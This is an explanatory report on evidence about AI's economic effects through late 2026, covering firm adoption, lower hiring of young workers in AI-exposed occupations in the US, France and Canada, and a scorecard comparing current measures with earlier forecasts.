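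Slight evidence suggests that some firms are making the unrecorded investment that the productivity J-curve requires. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave in 2019 for using AI with later data on their industries. They often found no clear link, but AI use was associated with more intensive research and development. They suggest that firms may be planning changes that don't yet show up in the output figures. The 2019 adopters were using a very different kind of AI, so we can infer little from this finding about chatbots or agents.

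### Are young people losing jobs to AI?

The evidence on young workers is the most worrying, and economists disagree about what it means. *No Widespread Displacement…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) now tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, in partnership with the research arm of the payroll company ADP.

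A gap of 19% compares employment in the exposed group with employment among its peers, so it can differ from the share of jobs the exposed group lost. If employment fell from 100 to 89 in the exposed group and grew from 100 to 110 among its peers, the gap would be 19%, but the exposed group would have lost only 11% of its jobs.

France shows a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article from the Banque de France, reports that since late 2022 employers have cut hiring of young people into permanent jobs more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Total headcount has not noticeably fallen. This can happen if fewer people leave their jobs, or if firms fill more of their vacancies with experienced staff. The French figures are therefore evidence that beginners find it harder to get hired, but not that AI is replacing existing workers.

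By contrast, Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy would produce that pattern, whereas AI should mainly affect jobs more exposed to it.

The three countries may simply differ, and exposure scores are a poor measure of who uses AI. On balance, AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to start in some office occupations, at least in the United States and France. The studies don't show a fall in total employment.

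### Ahead, on or behind

| Measure | Latest reading | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 | 20% to 23% (firms' own expectations in the six months to May) | Slightly ahead |
| Workers using generative AI for work | 40.5%, August 2026 | None | Faster than the computer |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78%, November 2025 | None | Cannot tell |
| Work hours assisted | 5.3%, August 2026 | About 5% (on the expert panel's path to 8% in 2027) | On forecast for level; behind on growth |
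| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Over $100 billion a year, July 2026 | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Well ahead |
| Businesses paying for AI through Ramp | 55.9%, September 2026 | None | Cannot tell |
| Total employment and productivity | Small effects, mid-2026 | No large effect yet | On forecast |
| Young workers in exposed occupations | 19% below peers, August 2026 | None | Cannot tell |

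Employment and productivity are on forecast, but this is weak evidence about AI's eventual effect, because almost everyone expected little change by now, including those who thought AI would eventually transform the economy. Forecasts of larger changes are for later years. For example, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 61% by 2030, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Part of that fall would be due to an ageing population.

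The missing forecasts matter most for interpreting the data on young workers. The 19% gap can't show that AI's effects have come early, because nobody had recorded how large a gap to expect. People who already expected AI to eliminate junior jobs will see it as confirmation, but skeptics can cite the evidence from Canada.

### Measurements of older models

All of these figures reflect the use of models that are now out of date. Yotzov and colleagues finished their survey in January 2026, when the best agent could complete only a few per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The executives they surveyed were also looking back over three years, and for most of that time chatbots were the only AI that most firms could use. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, a month before the Center for AI Safety reported a score of 16.1% on the index. The latest Census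 figure covers the two weeks to 1 November, and eight days later Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%.

That nine in ten executives saw no effect is therefore good evidence that chatbots had changed little at most firms, but very weak evidence about agents that can finish two-fifths of a set of freelance jobs, since hardly any firm had tried one. The lag also doesn't justify assuming that large effects have already begun, because most executives had still seen no effect after their firms had been able to use chatbots for three years.

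Bick and colleagues survey workers every quarter, so their November 2026 results should be the first to include people who have used Fable 5.2, and will help show whether August's fall was real. Evidence about employment will take longer. The Census Bureau waited two years between its surveys asking firms how AI had affected their headcount, and if it waits that long again, the next answers will arrive in early 2028.
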